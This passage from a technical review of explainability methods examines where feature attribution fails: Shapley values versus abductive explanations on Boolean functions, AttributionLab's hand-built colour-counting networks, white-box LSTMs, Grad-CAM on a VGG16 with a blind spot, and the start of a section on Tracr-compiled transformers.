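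The theorems for methods that work backwards through a network are narrower than the table suggests. Deng and colleagues treat one neuron as the output and the layer just before it as the inputs, except for LRP-ε, where they rely on an earlier proof that it equals Gradient×Input in ReLU networks. They did not test any of these methods experimentally, reasoning that the formulas mainly describe the step between layers. A rule that is faithful at every step may still be unfaithful across the whole network, as Sundararajan and Najmi show for Deep SHAP with the function x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1). Deep SHAP gives scores of ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and then by x₃, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first. The Shapley value of the whole function is ⅓ for each input in either case.

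The same dependence on arrangement can produce leakage. For inputs that are never negative, the expressions

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

are always equal, so f = x₃ + A − B is simply x₃. DeepLIFT Rescale divides a neuron's change from its baseline value in proportion to the changes in its weighted inputs. At the point (3, 1, 1), with a zero baseline, A rises from 0 to 1 while its weighted inputs change by 3 and −1, so x₁ scores 1.5 and x₂ scores −0.5. In B, the inner neuron rises by 2 and x₂ again contributes −1, so the scores are 2 and −1. Subtracting the second pair from the first leaves −0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, neither of which the function uses, beside a score of 1 for x₃. DeepLIFT Rescale satisfies all three principles within each layer, yet half of its absolute credit here goes to unused inputs. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 on both A and B, because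 it depends only on the function and not on how a network computes it, and the two pairs cancel.

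## Exhaustive tests on small Boolean functions

A single formula can show that a method makes an error, but not how often the error occurs. Researchers can count how often it occurs across small Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. A function of m Boolean inputs has a truth table with 2^m rows, so there are 2^(2^m) different functions: 256 for three inputs, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five. A computer can therefore go through every function of four inputs and calculate the exact Shapley values at every row.

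The truth table also shows which inputs are enough to determine an output. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared this information with Shapley values. They found that Shapley values often give credit to inputs that a prediction did not need, and concluded that the values mislead people. Their counts are exact, but whether the values are misleading depends on what the credit is supposed to mean.

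### Sets of inputs that settle a prediction

Let κ be a Boolean function and v the point whose output needs explaining. A set X of inputs is sufficient for the prediction if

κ(x) = κ(v) for every point x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any input is removed. It amounts to a rule with no unnecessary conditions, such as "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then the output is 0". Huang and Marques-Silva call an input relevant to a prediction if at least one abductive explanation contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. The irrelevant inputs are thus the unused ones and the locally irrelevant ones.

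Their main example has three inputs:

κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃)

Here the output equals x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. At the point (1, 0, 1), the output is therefore x₂, which is 0. The values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee that output whatever x₃ is, and {x₁, x₂} is the only abductive explanation, so x₃ is locally irrelevant.

To compute Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva define v(S) as the average output over all points that match (1, 0, 1) on the inputs in S, counting every point equally. The inputs are then independent, so conditional and independent replacement give the same averages, and the dispute over which to use does not affect these Shapley values.

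| Inputs present | Average output v(S) | Enough to guarantee the output of 0? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | no |
| x₁ | 0.5 | no |
| x₂ | 0.25 | no |
| x₃ | 0.75 | no |
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | yes |
| x₁, x₃ | 0.5 | no |
| x₂, x₃ | 0.5 | no |
| all three | 0 | yes |

Input x₃ raises the average output from 0.5 to 0.75 when it comes first, as it does in a third of all orders. It raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5 when it comes second, after x₂, as it does in a sixth of them. It has no effect when it comes after x₁. Its score is therefore 0.25/3 + 0.25/6 = 0.125. The scores of x₁ and x₂ are −0.25 and −0.375, and the three scores sum to −0.5, which is the output of 0 minus the overall average of 0.5.

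A relevant input can also score zero, as x₁ does at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1. Both {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} are abductive explanations, so all three inputs are relevant. But fixing x₁ raises the average output by 0.25 when only x₂ is already fixed and lowers it by 0.25 when only x₃ is. These changes cancel, so its score is zero.

### All 65,536 functions of four inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva then examined every Boolean function of four inputs at each of its 16 points, 1,048,576 instances in all. They looked for four kinds of mismatch and ranked inputs by the absolute value of their scores.

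| Mismatch | Cases | Functions with at least one | Share of functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero score | 781,696 | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant input ranks above a relevant one | 105,184 | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant input scores zero | 43,008 | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| The first and third occur in the same instance | 5,728 | 2,592 | 3.96% |

The paper's text gives the second percentage as 61.75%, but its table correctly gives 61.72% (40,448 out of 65,536). This is the share of functions for which an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one at one or more of the 16 points, not an error rate for predictions. The 105,184 cases are about 10% of the instances, and affected functions have 2.6 such points on average.

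The figure of 781,696 counts locally irrelevant inputs that received credit, so one instance with two such inputs can add two to it. None of these cases involves an unused input, because unused inputs score zero under independent replacement. The truth tables contain 800,128 cases in which an input is used but locally irrelevant, and the first mismatch occurs in about 98% of them.

In more than 1,500 instances, every irrelevant input had a higher score in absolute value than every relevant one. In one of these instances, the function outputs 0 only when x₁ = 0 and the other three inputs differ from (0, 0, 1) in exactly one place. At (0, 0, 0, 1) the output is 1, and the only abductive explanation is {x₂, x₃, x₄}. Each of these three inputs scores 0.12, while the irrelevant x₁ scores −0.17.

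### The SHAP software against exact values

The project had begun with the narrower question of whether the SHAP software reproduces the exact values it is meant to approximate. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten Boolean inputs. They converted the trees into d-DNNF circuits, a restricted form of logic circuit for which exact Shapley values can be computed quickly. They gave SHAP uniformly sampled data so that both calculations used the same assumption about the inputs.

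SHAP's scores essentially never equalled the exact ones, so the comparison used the inputs' ranking by score instead. SHAP's ranking matched the exact one in 113 of 3,200 instances (3.5%), all from two of the datasets. In about 70% of the instances, SHAP put more than four pairs of inputs in the wrong order.

Requiring an exact match is strict, however, because a single swap between two inputs with tiny scores counts as a failure. Nearly all of the instances came from datasets with nine or ten inputs, which form 36 or 45 pairs, and about 70% of the instances had at most eight pairs in the wrong order. SHAP's order therefore usually resembled the exact one without matching it. This may be good enough for a rough ranking, but it doesn't show that SHAP identifies the two most important inputs correctly.

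The exact Shapley values for the same circuits also ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one, in 3.1% of the instances for one dataset and up to 59.4% for another. Reducing SHAP's approximation errors would bring it closer to the exact values but would not correct these rankings.

### Larger functions and published decision trees

A search through all functions stops being practical at five inputs, so the mismatches might have been peculiar to very small functions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, ruled this out by constructing examples of any size. The simplest construction starts with two different functions, κ₁ and κ₂, such that κ₂ is 1 wherever κ₁ is. A new input then chooses between them:

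κ = κ₁ if xₙ = 0, and κ = κ₂ if xₙ = 1

At a point where xₙ = 1 and both functions output 0, any set of the other inputs that guarantees κ₂ = 0 also guarantees κ₁ = 0, so no abductive explanation includes xₙ. But setting xₙ to 1 raises the average output, because κ₂ outputs 1 more often than κ₁ does, so xₙ receives a positive score.

With four or more inputs, another construction gives the largest score to an irrelevant input, xₙ. The output is 1 only if xₙ = 1 and exactly one of the other inputs is 0. When every input is 1, the output is 0 and xₙ is irrelevant, because the other inputs guarantee that output whatever the value of xₙ. With four inputs, xₙ scores 0.17 and each of the others −0.12. The difference in magnitude grows with the number of inputs. With eleven, xₙ scores 0.090 and each of the ten relevant inputs −0.0095.

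These proofs establish that such functions exist at every size, but not how common the mismatches are among large functions, let alone among those that training produces. Huang and Marques-Silva leave the distribution of mismatches to future research.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) provides some evidence on less artificial models, including two previously published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 instances. The same happened in 82 of 486 instances for a textbook's tree that judges whether a fruit is ripe. For five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to a third. All of these models are still small enough for exact calculation.

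The meningitis tree's prediction for one patient illustrates the mismatch. The patient's age, together with either the absence of vomiting or the place of residence, guarantees the prediction of class 1. The patient has no petechiae, small skin spots that would guarantee class 1 by themselves. Their absence is irrelevant to the prediction but scores −0.14, while vomiting and residence score 0.04 each.

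### Whether the credit is an error

The credit for x₃ in the three-input example does not break the rule that unused inputs score zero, because κ uses x₃: its output is x₃ when x₁ = 0. The credit is not leakage in the sense of a misplaced share either, because the Shapley value divides every effect among the inputs that produce it. With the averages in the table as v(S), x₃ has an effect of 0.25 on its own, and the pair {x₁, x₃} has an interaction effect of −0.25. x₃ receives all of the first and half of the second, for a total of 0.125. The calculation is correct, so the objection has to be that these are the wrong effects to divide.

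Huang and Marques-Silva argue that people who ask why a model made a prediction want to know which inputs mattered to it. An irrelevant input is never needed to guarantee the output. Nor is it needed to change the output, because every smallest set of changes that alters the prediction involves only relevant inputs. They connect this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's output. If an adversarial example changes an irrelevant input, another with fewer changes exists that leaves that input alone. Someone who trusts the Shapley ranking may therefore examine an irrelevant input and overlook a relevant one.

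In a 2010 paper that introduced much of this use of Shapley values, Strumbelj and Kononenko promised that an input with no influence on the prediction would receive a contribution of zero. They did not define influence, but Huang and Marques-Silva say that their own examples disprove the promise under the ordinary meaning of the word.

Huang and Marques-Silva report that critics of their earlier papers objected that Shapley values and abductive explanations may simply measure different things. They answer that they cannot think of a meaning for Shapley values that would not mislead people in the worst cases. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend reading the public reviews.

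A nonzero Shapley value for a locally irrelevant feature can still be meaningful. Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and has never defaulted. If an applicant has a high income and a past default, the default alone guarantees refusal, so income is locally irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average approval rate is 0.25, and the Shapley values are +0.125 for income and −0.375 for the default. Income's value is positive because a high income makes approval more likely than it would be for an applicant about whom nothing is known. The applicant may want to know this, but it is not a reason for the refusal.

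Much of the problem in this example comes from ranking scores by absolute size, which treats a point in the applicant's favour as a lesser reason for refusal. The missing petechiae raise the same problem, because they count against class 1 although the tree predicts it. Keeping only the scores that point towards the prediction would also remove x₃ from the three-input example, but this would not always work. In one three-input function that Huang and Marques-Silva construct, x₁ = 0 guarantees an output of 0, but the locally irrelevant x₂ still scores −0.04, in the direction of the prediction.

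An irrelevant input can still determine whether changing another input changes the output, so the claim that it plays no role is also too strong. At (1, 0, 1), changing x₁ to 0 changes the output to 1, but only because x₃ is 1. At (1, 0, 0), the same change leaves the output at 0. Changing the prediction doesn't require changing x₃, but working out the effect of changing x₁ requires knowing x₃.

The two measures also respond differently to how common each input value is. If x₁ is 0 with probability p and the other two inputs remain evenly split, the Shapley value of x₃ at (1, 0, 1) is p/4, which is 0.125 when p is one half and 0.0025 when p is 1%. Abductive explanations do not depend on p as long as x₁ = 0 remains possible, because a sufficient set must guarantee the output at every point in the domain. This strictness is useful in a safety check, but it also means that a combination of inputs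 nobody has observed can determine whether an input is relevant. Independent replacement can similarly base a score on points outside the data.

### Changing the value function

The 2023 papers presented the mismatches as a refutation of Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) narrows the criticism to the function v(S), usually an average output, and keeps the Shapley formula that divides it among the features. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also attributes the flaws solely to the choice of v.

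Their main replacement is

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

An input then receives credit only in orders where adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. The Shapley–Shubik index uses the same calculation to measure a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Létoffé and colleagues prove that an input's score is zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and that no score is negative. In the three-input example at (1, 0, 1), the scores depend on v as follows.

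| Definition of v(S) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output, all points equally likely | −0.25 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| Output with absent inputs set to the baseline (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with absent inputs set to the baseline (1, 1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 if S is sufficient, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two middle rows show that using a baseline does not ensure that the scores reflect relevance. With the first baseline, the irrelevant x₃ receives as much credit as x₂, and the relevant x₁ gets none. With the second, x₁ and x₃ both score zero, because x₁ has the same value in the input and the baseline, and x₃ has no effect while x₁ is 1. The scores exist for any baseline, but the calculation may leave out points of the domain that can determine which inputs are relevant. Létoffé and colleagues therefore overstate their proof by saying that Baseline Shapley is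 "only well-defined" when all inputs are Boolean and the baseline is the opposite of the input everywhere.

The replacement scores can be computed from a truth table in time polynomial in the table's size. For d-DNNF circuits, ordinary Shapley values are also quick to compute, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm exists unless P = NP. Huang and Marques-Silva had anticipated this result. Computing any score that is zero exactly for irrelevant inputs also shows which inputs are relevant, and determining relevance is NP-complete for these circuits.

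A cheaper proposal defines v(S) as the share of points agreeing with S that have the same prediction as the point under study. This fixes a problem that arises when a model has more than two possible outputs. Létoffé and colleagues use a small regression tree with the outputs

f = 1 if x₁ = 1, f = −½ if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and f = 1½ if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ alone guarantees it. Yet the ordinary Shapley value is 0 for x₁ and ¼ for x₂, because the average depends on the output values when x₁ = 0. If v(S) is instead the share of points with an output of exactly 1, x₁ scores ½ and x₂ scores 0. For a classifier with arbitrarily numbered classes, this change also prevents renumbering the other classes from altering the scores.

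Létoffé and colleagues built this version on top of the SHAP software and tested it on six small decision trees with several classes. The original software ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, and the modified version did so in none. For a Boolean function, however, the modification leaves v(S) unchanged if the prediction is 1 and only reverses the signs of the scores if the prediction is 0. In the three-input example the scores become 0.25, 0.375 and −0.125, so x₃ still gets a nonzero score.

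The version based on sufficiency removes that credit but loses information that the average retains. It values a set of inputs that secures the prediction in 99% of cases no higher than one that secures it in 1%. The score for the refused applicant's income drops to zero, so it no longer shows that a high income favours approval. The scores for a prediction also always sum to 1, rather than to the difference between the output and its average.

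For numerical outputs, one must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), which calls the new values "corrected SHAP scores", treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance δ. In the regression tree at (1, 1), any δ below ½ makes x₁ the only relevant input, with a score of 1. At δ = ½, the output of 1½ counts as the same as 1, so fixing x₂ = 1 is also sufficient and the two inputs score ½ each. The 2024 paper states a tolerance of exactly ½ for this tree but treats 1½ as different from 1, which is the only reason x₂ is irrelevant there.

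## Neural networks with weights set by hand

Many attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and LRP, use the values of hidden neurons, which formulas and truth tables do not have. Testing these methods therefore requires a neural network whose workings are known. Training a network on data with planted features is not enough, because the network may not use those features, so some researchers design the weights as well as the data.

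### Why planted features are not enough

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on just two images and found that it was perfectly accurate but used only the objects at the edge. One image showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other showed a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. To find out which objects the network used, they split each image into two new ones, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge images correctly but only one of the two central images, which is no better than guessing.

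Their conclusion that the network ignored the centre completely goes slightly beyond this evidence. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so the central objects could have shifted the scores without changing the winner. Two images also make a shortcut very easy to find. Still, one example is enough to show that a network can reach perfect training accuracy without using every planted feature. Zhang and colleagues connect this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many equally accurate models use different information.

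Setting the weights by hand removes this uncertainty. It also removes the blame problem that Akhavan Rahnama describes. Because the network's behaviour is known, an unexpected score must come from the method, its settings or the tester's idea of the right answer.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

In the main AttributionLab task, each image has four shapes in different colours on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). The label is whichever of those four colours has the most pixels. Each pixel inside a shape has a 50% chance of being replaced with the background colour.

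The network has to recognise exact colours, which it does with a detector for whole numbers. The detector's basic part is a step:

I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

For whole numbers, this is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one step from another isolates a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

With N = 5, an input of 4 leaves both steps at 0, and an input of 6 sets both to 1, so the output is 0 either way. An input of 5 sets only the first step to 1, and the output is 1. Three such detectors identify a colour (R, G, B):

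C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

The result is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. The network applies a detector for each target colour to every pixel.

Convolutional layers then count the detections. In the simplest version, all their weights are 1, and each layer adds up small blocks that do not overlap. Adding up 3 × 3 blocks, and then the 2 × 2 block of sums, reduces a 6 × 6 map to one total. Training is unlikely to produce such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also built a counter with uneven ones. For example, one filter can count a pixel as 0.5 and another as 1.5 if the next layer halves both values and adds them to get 1.

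The counts pass unchanged through a final group of layers, included only because image classifiers usually end with similar layers. A softmax function then turns the counts into probabilities that sum to 1, so a pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability and a pixel of a competing colour lowers it. The ground-truth mask assigns +1 to pixels of the winning colour, −1 to pixels of competing colours and 0 to the background.

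So far, the network ignores any colour it was not built to detect. Trained networks often respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, and Zhang and colleagues imitate this with extra channels:

R(r, g, b) = ReLU(1 − Σ Cᵢ(r, g, b))

The sum covers the target colours and the background, so these channels switch on for every other colour. Random connections lead from these channels into the counter, so a pixel of an unfamiliar colour can change the counts arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues call this the unseen data effect.

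A second task uses black and white pixels, and the output is the number of white pixels modulo 30 (the remainder after division by 30). The network finds the remainder by repeated subtraction. For 8 modulo 5, it computes 8, 3 and 0 (setting negative results to zero), takes the differences 5 and 3, and deletes the 5, leaving 3. One of the AttributionLab networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as ResNet-8, a small standard image classifier.

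### What the F1 score measures

Let aⱼ be the score of pixel j and gⱼ its value in the mask. AttributionLab calculates

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Zhang and colleagues compare positive scores with the winning colour's pixels, negative scores with the competing colours' pixels, and all scores, regardless of sign, with both. Precision is the share of credit that goes to pixels with a nonzero mask value. Before calculating recall, they divide the positive scores by the largest positive score and the negative scores by the absolute value of the most negative score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a method needs an F1 of at least 0.5 to pass.

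Because the scores are rescaled, doubling all of them leaves F1 unchanged, so the test cannot detect incomplete credit or over-crediting. It does penalise uneven credit. For example, a method that gives the background no credit still fails if it gives one of 100 relevant pixels a score of 10 and the other 99 a score of 1. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.109 and its F1 is about 0.20. However, a method that gives every pixel in the image the same score passes the comparison without signs if at least a third of the pixels are relevant.

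The mask also assumes a particular baseline. The network uses background pixels too, because painting one of them red would raise the red count. They should score 0 only if the baseline is the background colour, since they then already have their baseline values.

### Which methods passed

Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), scattering positive and negative credit over the background. It passed when the baseline was the true background color, (20, 20, 20), although the two colors are hard to tell apart by eye.

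This is a serious practical problem because black is a common default, but it does not prove that the formula leaks. Black is not a colour this network was designed to handle, so changing a background pixel from black to dark grey switches off the extra channels and changes the output. A complete method has to assign that change to some pixels. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline explains how the output differs from that of a black image, while the mask is correct for a different comparison.

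Occlusion improved for the same reason when Zhang and colleagues replaced black with the true background, but its precision remained below the best possible. They hid patches of 5 × 5 pixels, and a patch inside a shape contains many background pixels, which all receive the patch's score. This is the same patch leak as in the four-input function, on a larger scale.

LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs of many partly erased images, has a similar weakness. It treats each segment of the image as one input, so all the pixels in a segment get the same score. Its results differed noticeably between two standard segmentation algorithms and improved substantially with a newer one, the Segment Anything Model. The newer algorithm also gave cleaner maps on two classifiers trained on photographs, though Zhang and colleagues could judge those maps only by eye.

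Deep SHAP found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It scored well when the comparison ignored signs and poorly otherwise. Zhang and colleagues suggest using it to locate relevant inputs and ignoring the sign. They list a black baseline in their settings for Deep SHAP, so some of the sign errors may come from the extra channels.

Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backwards, found most of the winning colour's pixels but none from the competing colours. Zhang and colleagues explain that such methods usually start from the class score before the softmax. That score is the count of one colour's pixels, and pixels of other colours do not reduce it. Giving those other pixels zero attribution is therefore correct as an explanation of the count but wrong as an explanation of the probability.

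On the remainder task, where black is the true baseline, LRP, Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients had the best possible precision and recall for nearly all images. Integrated Gradients cannot match the mask exactly on every image. The s white pixels in an image all play the same role, so each one's exact score is (s modulo 30)/s. With 100 white pixels, that score is 0.1, which is rescaled to 1. With 90, it is 0, although the mask value is still 1 and removing any one white pixel would change the output from 0 to 29. As with XOR, the correct complete score here is 0 even though the function uses the input.

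### Checking the usual tests

Researchers can also use AttributionLab to check the indirect tests they apply to ordinary networks, because the ground truth is known. Deletion erases pixels in order of their scores and records how fast the predicted probability falls. Insertion adds them to a blank image and records how fast it rises. Sensitivity-N erases random sets of N pixels and measures the correlation between the change in output and the summed scores of the erased pixels. All three used black as the replacement colour, and black triggers the extra channels.

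Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each test and by F1, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings. The published correlations are lower when the unseen data effect is present. However, they don't match the rankings printed in the same paper, which give different values:

| Test | With the effect, as published | With the effect, from the printed ranks | Without it, as published | Without it, from the printed ranks |
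|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Both sets of numbers support the same conclusion, but the comparison has other problems. The rankings with the effect use the F1 for positive scores, while those without it use the F1 that ignores signs. According to an appendix, the network described as free of the effect kept the extra channels in its colour detector and was still susceptible to the effect, and the correlations did not improve significantly. With only eight methods, moderate correlations can also arise by chance.

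The numbers are therefore weak evidence for how much the effect distorts these tests. Under this design, the effect can still distort them, because black pixels change the counts even when they replace background pixels that contributed nothing.

On the remainder task the correlations were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00, largely because of how Zhang and colleagues modified the tests. Erasing many white pixels at once can leave the remainder unchanged, so they erased one pixel at a time and counted the steps at which the output changed. As they point out, that count equals the number of white pixels erased, which makes the modified tests another way of measuring agreement with the mask.

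### Hand-built networks for text

Three years before AttributionLab, Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, had set weights by hand for networks that process strings of symbols. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, takes in one symbol at a time and updates a memory c:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here g is the new content, and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add.

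Hao built networks for three tasks. The counting task is to decide whether a string contains more a's than b's. The network adds a fixed amount to its memory for each a and subtracts the same amount for each b. The subsequence task is to decide whether any of the pairs ab, bc, cd and dc occurs in order, with or without other symbols in between, so acb qualifies. The bracket task is to determine which closing bracket must come next. Its network stores the open brackets in a stack, and specifying it takes several pages of matrices. Tracr, a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights, later automated this kind of work.

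For the subsequence task, Hao built two networks that give the same answer for every string. One keeps seven counters, four for the symbols seen so far and three for the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier symbol. The other simulates a finite-state automaton. At each step it clears its memory and stores a new state, which contains all the information the network needs about the string so far.

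Hao tested occlusion, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and saliency, which is the plain gradient. Each symbol enters the network as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Hao adds up the scores for the vector's entries to get one score per symbol. A vector of zeros represents a missing symbol.

Only Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients fully met Hao's expectations, and only on the counting task, where they gave positive scores to the a's and negative scores to the b's. Saliency gave zero to every symbol because the slopes for a and b are equal and opposite, so they cancel when summed. LRP gave zero to any opening part of a string with as many a's as b's. Hao suspected that this happened because the counter is at zero after such a part, which leaves LRP no value to pass back. To check, Hao built versions whose gates did not open or close fully, so that the counter never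 returned exactly to zero. These zero scores then appeared in only 0.2% of 1,000 test strings, compared with 99.8% with nearly saturated gates, but the network's accuracy also fell from 100% to 90.1%.

On the subsequence task, Hao expected credit for exactly those symbols that form one of the pairs. In aacb, these are both a's and the b. On the counter network, occlusion and Gradient×Input gave both a's zero, as they did for the inputs of OR. LRP gave no credit to the first symbol of each pair, because that symbol only opens a gate in this network and LRP's rule passes no credit through gates.

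The automaton network was harder for every method. Saliency, Gradient×Input and LRP gave credit only to the last symbol. Occlusion gave credit to the c in acb, although c is locally irrelevant because any three-symbol string that starts with a and ends with b qualifies. Occlusion replaces c with a vector of zeros, which clears the network's memory and returns it to its starting state. This erases the record of the a and changes the answer. The network does respond to the zero vector this way, but a zero vector is not a symbol and never occurs in a real string. Like a black pixel in AttributionLab, it is a poor way to represent a missing input for this network.

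Hao compared the methods numerically by deleting the highest-scoring symbol from a string, recalculating the scores, and repeating this until none of the four pairs remained. Deleting a symbol leaves a valid string, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the average share of each string that had to be deleted, over 100 random strings, where lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
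|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient×Input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated Gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and close to chance on the other. This seems to contradict its guarantee of giving equal scores to networks that compute the same function. Hao found similar variation among three versions of the counter network, which add tanh(u) per symbol, with u set to 8, 16 or 64. These amounts differ by less than 0.001, but the three networks' scores for the string accb looked clearly different, and Hao concluded that the guarantee means little in practice.

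The three functions are nearly identical on real strings, but Integrated Gradients also evaluates them on inputs that contain fractions of symbols. A tenth of the way along the line from the baseline to the string, the amounts added are 0.66, 0.92 and 1.00. The guarantee does not apply here because it requires the functions to be equal everywhere along that line.

On the bracket network, all three gradient-based methods gave zero to every symbol. Hao attributes this to saturation, which makes the slope zero almost everywhere. That explains the zeros for saliency and Gradient×Input, but exact Integrated Gradients scores cannot all be zero when the output differs from the output at the baseline. The numerical sum must have missed the short stretches of the line from baseline to input where the output changes, as it can for an AND of 100 inputs. LRP was the only method to give reasonable results.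 It marked the bracket that needed closing, and often gave smaller scores to other open brackets.

### What one failure proves

Zhang and colleagues state the logic of such tests formally. Let F be a class of models, M a measure of how faithful an attribution is, and γ a pass mark. An attribution method is faithful across the class if

M(attribution of f) ≥ γ for every model f in F

A single model with a lower result refutes this claim, while a pass establishes it only for the model tested. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly concludes that data with a known ground truth can provide only partial validation, since no benchmark can cover every realistic situation. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) widens the coverage with a collection of small hand-built networks, each isolating one kind of behaviour.

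A failure also applies to a method together with its settings, as the two baselines for Integrated Gradients show. It counts against a claim about trained networks only if the claim also covers the hand-built network. Zhang and colleagues chose a conventional architecture and a realistic size for that reason. They acknowledge that an evaluation using only designed networks might be biased, and that their settings may look primitive compared with networks trained on real data. They also claim that a method that fails in the laboratory is unreliable outside it, but this does not follow from the test, because the failure could be due to something that trained networks lack.

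The colour detector has at least one feature of that kind. I_N rises from 0 at N − 1 to a peak of 1 at N and returns to 0 at N + 1. Every target colour lies exactly at the top of such a peak, where the slope is undefined and the gradient depends on a software convention. On the line from the background colour to the orange (255, 127, 0), the detector's output stays at zero until the last 1/362 of the way. Gradient descent would be unlikely to find a detector like this because it needs nonzero slopes to learn from.

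### A trained network with a blind spot

The resemblance problem is smaller if researchers fix only a few weights and train the rest. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified the image classifier VGG16 so that it could not use the bottom of a picture. They permanently set to zero all the weights leading from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolutional map. Neighbouring rows of the map cover overlapping areas, so the part of the picture the model cannot use is smaller, at 54 of 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. Researchers can instead train the whole network and then convert it into a readable decision tree, as in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025).

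They trained the rest of the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network chose the right label for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the blind spot. The result is a realistic classifier with many inputs that are unused in the strictest sense.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and seven related methods on two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture showed one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind spot. The researchers measured the share of each map's strength that lay in the blind spot, defining strength as the square root of the sum of squared scores. An even map would get 49%.

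| Method | Composite photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Grad-CAM can give a score to parts of the picture the network didn't use because it gives each channel a single weight for the whole picture. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at both the top and the bottom of the picture, and the gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.5, so each place gets a score of 2. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so the top gets a score of 4 and the bottom gets 0.

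HiResCAM has a different fault on this network. The last convolutional map is much coarser than the image, and enlarging it to full size left the bottom 61% of the image with no credit. More than half of that area lies outside the blind spot, where it can affect the network's output.

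## Transformers compiled from programs

Setting a transformer's weights by hand would be slow, so *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler, also called Tracr, to do it. The compiler turns a program of a few lines into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Anyone who can read the program can then work out which tokens (the symbols or words of the input) each output depends on.

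A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every position in the input. Attention layers carry information from some positions to others. Small networks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. Every layer adds its results to the residual stream, where later layers can use them.

### Programs written in RASP

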